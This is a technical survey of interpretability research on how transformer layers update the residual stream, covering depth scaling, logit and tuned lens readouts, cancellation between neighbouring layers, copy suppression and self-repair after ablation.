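*Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recommends $\alpha = 1/2$ for blocks with a single weight matrix. The random initial contributions then have size $1/\sqrt{L}$ and partly cancel, while training adds changes of size $1/L$ that add up because they are strongly correlated. Both totals stay at a constant size as the network gets deeper. For $\alpha$ above 1/2 and up to 1, the paper finds a "redundant" limit in which nearby layers have similar outputs, as in a neural ODE. Over 1% of the depth, a smooth path at constant speed covers 1% of its length, but a random walk typically gets 10% as far from its starting point as it does over the full depth. A random walk therefore gives nearby layers more varied features.

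Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for $\alpha = 1$ in transformers and call their method CompleteP. They consider a block that multiplies the state by two weights, $W_2 W_1$. To keep the total effect of training constant, each weight must change by an amount of order $L^{\alpha-1}$. Multiplying out the new weights gives terms with one change, of order $L^{-1}$, and a term with both changes, of order $L^{\alpha-2}$. The ratio of the second to the first is $L^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, this ratio is 0.1 at 100 layers and 0.01 at 10,000, so as depth grows the block gradually loses the ability to learn anything that depends on both weights changing together. With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio doesn't depend on depth.

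Yang and colleagues had also found that in blocks with two or more layers of weights, such as transformer blocks, preserving variety forces those weights to act additively instead of multiplying each other's effects. The two groups disagree about which loss matters more, and the experiments favour Dey and colleagues. With $\alpha = 1$, the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers. At 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, CompleteP saved 11.8% of training compute for the best model shape and 34.4% for a 179-layer model, compared with a method that adjusts only for width. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ did worse than the width-only method in both cases.

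These results don't show that transformers trained this way are ODEs, because Dey and colleagues compared losses and learning rates, not the smoothness of the weights, and the image networks in the table above also had the factor $1/L$.

### Straight paths in image classifiers

We can also look for regularity by comparing how different layers respond to small changes in their input. The Jacobian $J_l$ is the matrix describing this response for layer $l$'s update, and its top singular vectors are the directions it amplifies most. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) found that in trained image classifiers these directions line up across layers, and the states of a given image are equally spaced along a straight line. In fully connected networks, each Jacobian also has rank at most the number of classes, so the layers respond mainly along a few directions.

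They also found that the strength of the top direction falls as $1/i$, where $i$ is the layer's position rather than the total number of layers. This follows from the equal spacing of the states. If the states are $v$, $2v$, $3v$ and so on, moving from $iv$ to $(i+1)v$ means adding $1/i$ times the current state. In a network with 16 blocks, the measured strengths followed $1/i$ closely once the alignment had begun.

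The alignment was absent before training, and it did not appear in networks without skip connections. Li and Papyan did not test transformers, and they trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that strengthens the effect. Within those limits, this is the best evidence that layers in trained image networks take similar steps, but it is not clearly evidence that later layers correct earlier mistakes. Li and Papyan compare the network to a set of conveyor belts, one for each class, and suggest that a misclassified image ends up on the wrong belt in the first few layers. The later layers would then carry it steadily further toward the wrong answer.

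### How the loss falls with depth

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from how much adding layers helps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations. Layers might compose increasingly abstract features, approximate a smooth process in finer steps as their number grows, or act as an ensemble, making similar contributions whose different errors partly cancel.

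They first measured the angle between successive states in Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, but most middle layers turned it by a similar small angle. This was true for 99.6% of tokens in the 410-million-parameter model, and the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. Across models, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly as $1/L$, so each middle layer changed the state's direction less in deeper models. This is evidence against the idea that each extra layer adds a new level of abstraction.

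A smooth process would also make neighbouring updates point in nearly the same direction, but their correlation was weak. Weakly correlated updates can still produce steady progress if their errors average out. Suppose each update consists of a shared part of length 1 and an independent error of length 3. Two such updates have a cosine of only 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. Over 100 layers, however, the shared parts add up to 100 and the errors to only about 30.

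Liu and colleagues then fitted the loss of about 200 training runs from Chinchilla, a 2022 family of language models, with separate terms for width $m$, depth $L$ and amount of data $D$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \text{constant}$$

The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ was 1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging predicts 1, because each layer contributes an error of order $1/L$, independent errors add up to $1/\sqrt{L}$, and the loss depends on the square of the total error. For a smooth process, Euler's method makes an error of order $1/L^2$ at each layer. If these errors are independent, they add up to $L^{-3/2}$, and the exponent is 3. Doubling the depth would then cut this part of the loss by a factor of eight instead of two.

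Small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" matched both predictions. The exponent was about 1 when the teacher's layers had independent weights and 3 when the layers were identical. But even with identical layers, the exponent was near 1 early in training, and this phase lasted much longer when the target distributions were sharply peaked. Next-token distributions are often peaked, and developers seldom train large language models until the loss stops falling. An exponent near 1 therefore does not rule out a smooth process on its own, and the weak correlation between updates is stronger evidence against one.

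The case against composition is also incomplete, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Layers could form groups with different jobs and average their errors within each group. When Liu and colleagues traced how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", two separate groups of layers mattered. An average over all tokens would also reveal little about the minority of predictions that need several steps of reasoning.

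Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, investigated why layers would average at all. Their small models receive a list of labeled vectors and must predict the average label of the two vectors most similar to a new one. With ordinary softmax attention, the loss fell as $1/L$ toward a floor for every data distribution they tried. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the loss stopped falling after one or two layers.

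In these softmax models every layer reads the same unchanged context, and the output is the average of the layers' $L$ predictions. Let $A$ be the mean squared error of one layer's prediction and $C$ the mean product of two different layers' errors. Expanding the square of the average gives

$$\text{loss} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

With $A = 1$ and $C = 0.2$, for example, the loss is 0.4 at 4 layers and 0.25 at 16, and it never falls below 0.2. Because the model is an ensemble by design, the $1/L$ scaling follows from arithmetic once $A$ and $C$ stabilize, as they did. Peng and colleagues report similar signs in models closer to standard transformers, where the formula need not apply.

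The easier task, copying the label of the single closest vector, gives the opposite result. One softmax layer solves it, and more layers don't help. Linear attention does keep improving with depth on this task. This is much closer to refinement than anything the softmax models do, because the first few layers capture the strongest patterns in the data and later layers add the weaker ones.

### Smooth paths and improving answers

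If a network approached a smooth limit, deleting one of its many layers or swapping two neighbouring layers would barely change the output. That result would be evidence that neighbouring layers make similar changes, but it wouldn't show whether the answer improves from layer to layer. Refinement also doesn't have to be smooth. Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each estimate is closer than the last, but the steps are far too unequal to form one gradual process.

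Suppose the right answer is 0, and compare $dx/dt = -x$ with $dx/dt = x$, both starting from 1. Ten layers approximating the first equation reach 0.349, and ten approximating the second reach 2.59. The paths are equally smooth, but only the first approaches the answer. If we add 0.1 to the starting state, the first process shrinks the difference to 0.037 by the end, while the second increases it to 0.27.

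## Do a language model's predictions improve steadily with depth?

Predictions can change smoothly from layer to layer while moving away from the right answer, so descent and convergence have to be tested separately from smoothness. For language models, those tests began with *interpreting GPT*, in which nostalgebraist decoded the layers of the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48, as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest readouts were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "an aut", for example, the guess changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". The KL divergence from the final output shrank gradually with depth, and the model's final choice usually ranked high by the middle layers.

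One easy prediction did not follow this pattern. The phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice in the text, so the model only had to copy the second "plasma" from the first. It did, but the word ranked low until the very last layers. These were a few examples from one model, and larger tests have since confirmed part of the pattern but found the rest to be more complicated.

### Does each layer lower the loss?

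Belrose and colleagues repeated the descent test of Jastrzębski and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the loss gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, although its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. Chance can't explain this, because each cosine compared vectors with 8,388,608 components, made by joining the vectors from all positions in a text, and 95% of the cosines between random vectors with that many components were above −0.0006.

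Because the positions are joined, a negative cosine for the whole text shows only that the updates lower the loss overall. The predictions for many individual tokens could still get worse.

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) looked at single predictions in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*. They had the same large GPT-2 model predict the last word of 330 English idioms and applied the logit lens after every layer. The median loss on the true last word fell at nearly every layer, both for idioms the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong.

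Some of that fall requires no knowledge of the idiom. A readout that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8. Spreading it evenly over only 1,000 plausible words lowers the loss to 6.9.

The median also hides reversals. For "pie in the", the top guess was "same" for nine layers, then mostly "midst", then "pudding", "mouth" and "pie", until it became "sky" at layer 38. For "great minds think", the top guess was the correct "alike" at layer 21, changed to "twice" at layer 22 and returned to "alike" at layer 23. For "never", "mind" became the top guess only at the last layer, with a probability of about 3%.

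### Do uncertain answers settle later?

Brothers and colleagues also proposed that the speed of convergence reflects the model's uncertainty. Their main evidence is the final loss measured against the model's own top choice, which averaged 0.43 for correct completions (a probability of about 65%) and 1.91 for wrong ones (about 15%). If we pick one correct and one wrong completion at random, the correct one has the lower loss 92% of the time.

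But this number is the model's final confidence, and computing it requires no intermediate state. It shows that confident completions tend to be correct, but not that they settle sooner. The layer-by-layer curves for correct and wrong completions separate, but they have to separate at some layer because they end at different heights.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, gave five models multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets and used the tuned lens to follow the probabilities of the answer labels from layer to layer. For each question, they recorded the layer after which the top label never changed. Confidence rose abruptly at about the same layers for correct and wrong answers, but levelled off lower for the wrong ones.

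Wrong answers tended to settle a little later than right ones, but the correlation was mostly weak. In the paper's table, 81 of 85 correlations are positive, but 58 are below 0.3 and the largest is 0.48. (The paper's text says 97% are positive and 80% are below 0.3, which the table doesn't support.) A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance, so timing is a poor way to detect wrong answers. This may change with ability, since in two of the five models the delay was significantly longer on datasets where the model was more accurate.

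### Frequent words first

A layer can improve a prediction by replacing the current top guess. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four open models and sorted each layer's top guess by how common the token is in Wikipedia. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early guesses, and nearly all of the early guesses that fell outside the 1,000 most common tokens.

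Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". The ten most common tokens account for about a quarter of all text, so guessing one of them is the best policy for a model that has not yet used the context. On this account, the early distribution resembles a prior, which the context then updates. The distribution can improve at every layer even if the final top guess is unrelated to the first.

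The frequent words might come from the tuned lens itself. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early guesses on the same models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens being unable to decode early states, and they checked the tuned lens in two ways. The average probability it gave each token matched the average in the final output. When they retrained it with the influence of "the" on the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most common early guess.

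The tuned lens could pass the first check, matching the model's average output distribution, even if an early state contained no information about the next token. It would then do best by always returning that average, so its top guess would be the same common word every time. The retraining is better evidence than this match, although it covers only one token. The early readouts do show that an affine map can extract little about the next token from early states. Whether we can conclude that the stream contains a guess at that point depends on how far we can trust the lens.

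How early the final prediction becomes the top-ranked one also depends on the kind of word. In Pythia 6.9B, determiners such as "the" first ranked top at around layer 5 of 32, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Part of this gap doesn't reflect computation, because a readout that always gives "the" is right from the first layer whenever the model ends up choosing "the". The effect is clearer for facts. When the correct answer was three tokens long, as "New York City" might be, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the first token is in the text, the others are much easier to predict.

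Because of these differences, an average curve can rise steadily even when no individual prediction improves gradually. For example, if every prediction jumped from wrong to right at a single layer, and the jumps were spread evenly over 32 layers, the average accuracy would rise in a straight line.

Gupta and colleagues also tested refinement directly by changing the draft. They took the state at the answer position while a model was classifying a text as positive or negative, and put it into the same layer of a run on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. After a swap in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. After a swap in a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The later layers can therefore recover from a badly wrong early state, at least enough to produce a letter, but the experiment did not test whether the letter was correct.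 The later layers may also recover more by using attention to retrieve information about the question from earlier positions than by correcting the draft.

### Measuring progress against other final states

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) tested convergence without a lens. They ran six open models from 2024 on 1,024 passages each and recorded the state at the last token after every layer. A passage's endpoint is its final state, and its alternatives are the endpoints of the other 1,023 passages. An alternative is a competitor at a given layer if it is closer to the state at that layer than the passage's own endpoint is. They measured closeness by both ordinary (Euclidean) distance and cosine.

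In all six models, and by both measures, the current state was closer to the passage's own endpoint than to the average alternative from the first layer onward. This is weaker evidence for an early draft than it might seem, because the endpoint equals the current state plus all later updates, so the two would tend to resemble each other even if those updates were random. The last input token also affects how similar they are. After the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of alternatives whose passages ended in the same token were competitors by cosine, against 6% of those ending in a different token. The passage's own endpoint was still closer on average after controlling for the last token, and also after removing alternatives from the same document.

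Beating the average is also a low bar. By Euclidean distance, five of the six models still had hundreds of competitors through much of their depth. Mudarisov and colleagues explain how both can be true with a simple model in which the alternatives point evenly in all directions of a $D$-dimensional space. If the state has a small cosine $a$ with its own endpoint, the share of alternatives that compete is about

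$$1 - \Phi(a\sqrt{D})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $D = 2500$ and $a = 0.01$, the own endpoint already beats the average, but about 316 of the 1,023 alternatives are closer. Raising $a$ to 0.06 leaves about one. A count of competitors can therefore collapse while the direction of the state changes only gradually. Real endpoints are not spread evenly, and distributions fitted to their actual spread predicted the counts on new passages more accurately.

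Distance can mislead in the opposite way. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the state's direction moved toward the endpoint while its Euclidean distance hardly changed. Let $s$ be the length of the state divided by the length of the endpoint, and $c$ the cosine between them. The squared distance, in units of the endpoint's squared length, is

$$s^2 + 1 - 2sc$$

If $s$ grows from 0.2 to 0.8 while $c$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the distance stays at exactly 1. Someone who plotted only the distance would conclude that those layers made no progress.

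The number of competitors generally fell with depth, but when measured by cosine, new ones also appeared along the way. This turnover was especially persistent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When measured by Euclidean distance, new competitors were rare through much of the network. The gains matter because a state that moved straight toward its endpoint could not acquire a new competitor.

To prove this, let $y$ be the passage's own endpoint and $z$ an alternative, and define the margin

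$$m(x) = \|x - z\|^2 - \|x - y\|^2 = 2x\cdot(y - z) + \|z\|^2 - \|y\|^2$$

The alternative competes at state $x$ exactly when $m(x)$ is negative. The terms in $\|x\|^2$ have cancelled, so the margin changes linearly along any straight line. At a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $x$ to $y$ it is

$$m\big((1-\lambda)x + \lambda y\big) = (1-\lambda)\,m(x) + \lambda\,m(y)$$

Suppose $z$ is not a competitor at $x$, so $m(x) \ge 0$. At the endpoint, $m(y) = \|y - z\|^2$, which is also nonnegative. The margin therefore stays nonnegative for the rest of the path, and $z$ never becomes a competitor. The argument works from any point on the line and at any speed, as long as the state doesn't move backwards. For cosine, the same proof applies to the margin $x\cdot(\hat{y} - \hat{z})$, where hats mark vectors rescaled to length 1.

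Every new competitor thus shows that the trajectory bent or doubled back. Growth in the stream's length can't explain new competitors measured by cosine, because cosine ignores length. But a state can gain a competitor while still getting closer to its own endpoint. Suppose the endpoint is at (4, 0), an alternative is at (4, 4), and the state moves from (0, 0) to (3, 3). The alternative becomes a competitor, yet the state's distance to its own endpoint drops from 4 to about 3.2. New competitors therefore rule out direct convergence but not a roundabout path. Mudarisov and colleagues caution that turnover does not establish an internal search among possible answers, and that nobody has tested whether these crossings affect the predicted token.

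### A jump at one layer

On multiple-choice questions, some models seem not to improve gradually at all. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question. They used the logit lens to rank the four option letters at every layer, and then averaged the rank of the letter that the model eventually chose. The hard decision layer is the layer at which this average rank improves most over the layer before. (The printed formula has the subtraction reversed and would select the layer where the rank worsens most.)

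Before that layer, the accuracy of the readouts was mostly near the 25% expected from guessing. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
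| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The "hard decision layer" is defined as the steepest step in a curve, so every model has one. The evidence for an abrupt decision is the size of the jump and whether it occurs at the same layer across datasets. This evidence is strong for Qwen, whose jump came at layer 25 on all four datasets. The average rank of its eventual choice was 2.42 just before that layer, close to the 2.5 of a random order, and 1.01 at that layer. The evidence is less clear for the other models. Llama gained another 17 points of accuracy after its jump, and the jump moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on SuperGPQA, the hardest dataset. Mistral's accuracy on SuperGPQA rose only from 0.27 to 0.33, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 100 questions.

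Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that developers could remove the layers after the jump for such tasks. That looks reasonable for Qwen when the answer options are labelled with ordinary letters, but Llama would lose much of its accuracy. Qwen would also lose accuracy with some other labels. When they used Roman numerals on one dataset, its accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.57 at layer 25 and reached 0.77 only by the last layer.

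Ranks, like competitor counts, also make changes look more abrupt than they are. If four letters have logits within 0.1 of each other, a gain of 0.2 can move one from last place to first. This can't fully explain Qwen's result, because a letter would have to overtake the others at the same layer on nearly every question. Something specific happens at that layer, but it might not be the choice of an answer.

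### Choosing an option before choosing its letter

To answer with a letter, a model has to work out which option is right and then find the letter attached to it. The readouts in these experiments come from the last position in the prompt and track only the letters, so they would not clearly favor any letter even if the model had already computed elsewhere that the third option was right.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on school science questions using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's state. In the middle layers, a probe could identify the winning option right after the model had processed the last option, before it reached the word "Answer". At the position where the model has to answer, probes could identify the winning option only in later layers, where their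 accuracy rose sharply.

To find out whether the early signal represented an option or a letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the option texts in place. Without retraining, the probes could still identify the winning option's position from the states just after the list, but they could not identify its new letter there at any layer. Near the answer position, the probes identified the new letter almost perfectly in the late layers but could no longer identify the option's position. Probes show that information is present, not whether the model uses it, but Wong and colleagues report that interventions along the probes' directions also support a two-step process in which the model selects an option and then finds its letter.

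Even at the last position, the state can determine the model's answer a few layers before the logit lens shows that answer clearly. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ran the language model Olmo 7B Instruct on two versions of a question with the correct option in different places, and copied the last position's state from one run into the other. Copying the state at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer to the other run's letter, while copying it from earlier layers generally was not. But in the logit lens, the largest increases for the chosen letter came at layers 26 and 29.

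With unfamiliar answer labels, the predictions looked more like a first guess followed by a correction. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes favoured A, B, C or D first and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers. The early readouts reflected the labels that usually appear in such questions, much as the first layers in Gupta and colleagues' work favoured frequent words. These readouts were wrong about the label even if the model had already picked the right option.

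## Do layers undo what earlier layers wrote?

A model can switch from favouring the label "A" to favouring "Q" in two ways. Later layers can add a larger score for "Q" and leave what earlier layers wrote for "A" in place, or they can subtract the score for "A". Only subtraction conflicts with persistence, the claim that what a layer writes stays in the residual stream.

Researchers first documented subtraction in single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output $b$ of one head in the first layer of a four-layer language model. To see how much of it remained in a later state $h$, they computed the projection ratio

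$$\frac{h \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

The ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to $b$ and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers hid $b$ from those heads, the ratio after that layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the heads were responding to $b$ itself. Elhage and colleagues had earlier suggested that such clearing could happen because the stream has limited room that layers can reuse.

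The first head's output points toward the token "bottom", which would complete "either on the top or on the". But the head's apparent contribution to that completion stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues replaced its input with unrelated text, so looking only at its output would give the wrong idea of its role.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of a word when earlier layers predict it will be repeated. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers raise the score of "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. The head attends to that "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers kept only this behaviour and replaced the rest of the head's output with its average, they preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

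Copy suppression violates persistence, yet it is one of the clearest cases of refinement in a language model. Early layers produce a draft prediction, and a later head weakens a part of it that is often wrong. The head's response also depends on the draft. McDougall and colleagues used sentences in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary hands something to someone, so the next word should be "John". When they removed three heads that copy "John" to the output, the suppressing heads attended less to "John" and lowered its score less.

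### Neighbouring layers oppose each other

These cases involve a few heads. Patrawala and colleagues looked for erasure between whole layers by computing the cosine between the updates of every pair of layers at the same token, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and a minimum of −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively correlated.

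If two neighbouring updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. The measured numbers are roughly what we would expect if each layer wrote something new and removed a fifth of what the previous layer had newly written. If the new parts are independent and equally long, this pattern gives neighbouring updates a cosine of −0.19 and updates two layers apart a cosine of zero.

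The opposition between neighbouring layers' updates is unlikely to be due to chance. Patrawala and colleagues count a cosine below −0.1 between two updates as a correction. For random vectors with as many dimensions as the state in Llama 3.1 8B, −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. Real updates favour certain directions, which makes large cosines more common, so the researchers also compared neighbouring layers' updates from different tokens. Those cosines averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 was still three standard deviations away. The opposition therefore depends on the second layer having received the first layer's update, rather than on the two layers always writing in opposite directions.

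This opposition develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition 5% of the way through pretraining, but by 21% opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it kept growing. To test for a direct causal link, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's update by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it on. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the update, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing update, especially early in the network.

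Numbers, dates and punctuation received the most corrections. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had on average 12.4 corrections across the network's layers, "sustainability" had 7.6, and the token that marks the start of the text had none. A separate measurement found about one more correction per token for every thousand tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections help with tokens whose meaning depends on context. But a fixed header probably explains part of the ranking, because "Jul" and "Today" each occurred exactly 100 times in 100 responses, with the same number of corrections every time.

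In their last experiment, Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the next layer shrinks the whole update or only parts of it. A small push $\Delta$ to a layer's input changes its update by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian. Each eigenvalue of $(J + J^\top)/2$ measures the layer's response to a push along the matching eigenvector. At −1 the layer cancels the push, at 0 it leaves the push unchanged, and at 0.5 it adds half as much again. The researchers examined the 50 eigenvectors that made up the largest share of the previous update. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, and elsewhere around 0.

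This fits their "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, in which one layer writes candidate features and the next uses context to remove the unsuitable ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this hypothesis. It is also relevant to tools that extract or amplify a single layer's features.

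### Does the next layer reject content?

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, did test it, and found little sign of selection. They first left out each layer's average update and the five components of the stream with the largest average updates, because these can dominate a cosine. They then divided what a layer writes along the previous update $v$ into three parts, measured as fractions of $v$:

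$$\text{net write along } v = A + C - D$$

$A$ is the attention sublayer's part, $C$ is what the MLP would write if $v$ were absent from its input, and $D$, called damping, is how much less the MLP writes because $v$ is present. In Llama-3.2-1B, $C$ was 0.28 and $D$ was 0.50, so the MLP's net write was −0.22.

Layers can damp a meaningless vector about as much as a real update, which we wouldn't expect if they were responding to the update's content. In the six models with the clearest opposition, the damping of random vectors of the same length as the real update accounted for 55% to 70% of the cancellation. Random vectors with the same statistics as the previous layer's updates accounted for 88% to 102%. In three models with weak opposition, the vectors matched only for length accounted for 40% to 50%, which met a condition that Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for rejecting their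 claim. But even in those models, layers damped the statistically matched vectors more than the real update, which is hard to explain if they were rejecting wrong content.

They also split the previous MLP's update into parts that raised the loss and parts that lowered it. The next MLP damped the harmful parts 0.98 to 1.02 times as strongly as the helpful ones. The test did detect selection when they added an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of the most harmful parts. The clusters of eigenvalues also appeared when they used another token's update, although the upper cluster was smaller. Tokens with digits had more cancellation, but not more of the kind specific to their own update. The one hint of selection was that, in three models, layers damped the output directions of tokens that didn't fit the context 4% to 14% more than those of tokens that did.

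Most of the damping comes from MLP neurons that still write a little when their gates are closed. In the models tested, each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream. One passes through an activation function and acts as a gate, and the other is used directly. A common choice of activation is SiLU, $\phi(t) = t/(1+e^{-t})$, which is slightly negative for negative inputs. If a neuron writes along the same direction it reads, and its direct reading is 2, a gate input of 1 makes it write +1.46. With a gate input of −1, the gate counts as closed, but the neuron still writes −0.54, against the direction it read. Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a typical token, so these small negative writes add up.

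When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the closed gates of one MLP in Llama-3.2-1B to exactly zero, the cosine between that layer's update and the previous layer's rose from −0.22 to +0.03. Gradually removing the gates' negative values while training Qwen2.5-0.5B further brought its cosine to +0.02, compared with −0.17 in a control model. This made its predictions worse, but control models whose predictions became equally bad for other reasons still had layers that opposed the previous update. Results from models trained from scratch are less consistent. In one of four small models without the negative values, layers still cancelled earlier updates, and in a public pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the one without negative values was closer to cancelling than the other.

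This also complicates the question of why GPT-2 and Phi lack the effect. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but dropout is only a conjectured explanation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found weak opposition in Phi-3-mini after removing the averages and the dominant components. GPT-2 has no gates, and its damping comes from other neurons. It also contains the copy-suppressing head, so a model can erase what earlier layers wrote even if its average cosine isn't negative.

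### Opposing updates can still converge

Suppose the right answer is 0, the state starts at 1, and each layer adds $-c$ times the current state.

| $c$ | States | Updates | Neighbouring updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.5, −0.25 | Same direction | Approaches 0 |
| 1.2 | 1, −0.2, 0.04 | −1.2, +0.24 | Opposite | Approaches 0 |
| 2.1 | 1, −1.1, 1.21 | −2.1, +2.31 | Opposite | Moves away |

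With $c = 1.2$, each layer overshoots and the next one corrects it. The two updates have a cosine of −1, far more negative than any in the language models, and the second reverses a fifth of the first. The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ still falls from 0.5 to 0.02 and then to 0.0008. With $c = 2.1$, the cosine is also −1, but the error grows. So the sign of the cosine doesn't show whether an answer is improving. Aligned updates are no more reliable as a sign of improvement, although some looped models have them. *Loop-μP* (2026) reports cosines of 0.60 to 0.70 between neighbouring passes, except for pairs that include the last pass.

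There is some reason to think real layers overshoot. Patrawala and colleagues note that a sublayer that reads a normalised copy of the stream has no information about the stream's magnitude, so it might write too much and leave the next layer to remove the excess. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because the opposition persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place normalisation differently.

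In Llama-3.2-1B, the next MLP writes +0.28 along the previous update when that update is absent and −0.22 when it is fully present. If the response is linear in between, it changes sign when 56% of the update is present, so the MLP pushes the stream toward a kind of target at a little over half of the previous update, much as the process in the table pushes the state toward 0. But there is no evidence that 56% gives a better prediction than 100%, and the equal damping of harmful and helpful parts suggests that the target doesn't depend on which parts are right.

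Persistence therefore fails as a strict claim in the five families, although most of an average update remains after the next layer. The similar steps claim is also doubtful, because updates that oppose each other can't be near copies. Whether neighbouring layers are interchangeable is a separate question, and answering it requires swapping or deleting them. Descent and convergence can still hold, since they concern the loss and the readouts, and the process with $c = 1.2$ satisfies both. The cosines don't show whether layers share coordinates, because subtracting a vector removes it from the stream even if its direction represents something different in the next layer.

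### What happens when a component is missing?

Damping has a side effect that resembles repair. If we remove the previous update in Llama-3.2-1B, the next MLP's write along that update's direction changes from −0.22 to +0.28, which makes up for half of the loss. Self-repair means that later components compensate when researchers ablate an earlier one. To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with zeros, an average or its output on another text.

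McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses offset about 70% of the drop in the score. The model had been trained without dropout, which an earlier hypothesis gave as the reason models learn such backups.

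Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the 0.3 difference. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

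Rushing and Nanda explain why refinement would predict this. If each layer reduces whatever error remains in the current guess, a missing contribution leaves a larger error for later layers to reduce. But they also found repair that involves no later layer at all. The final normalisation divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows:

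$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

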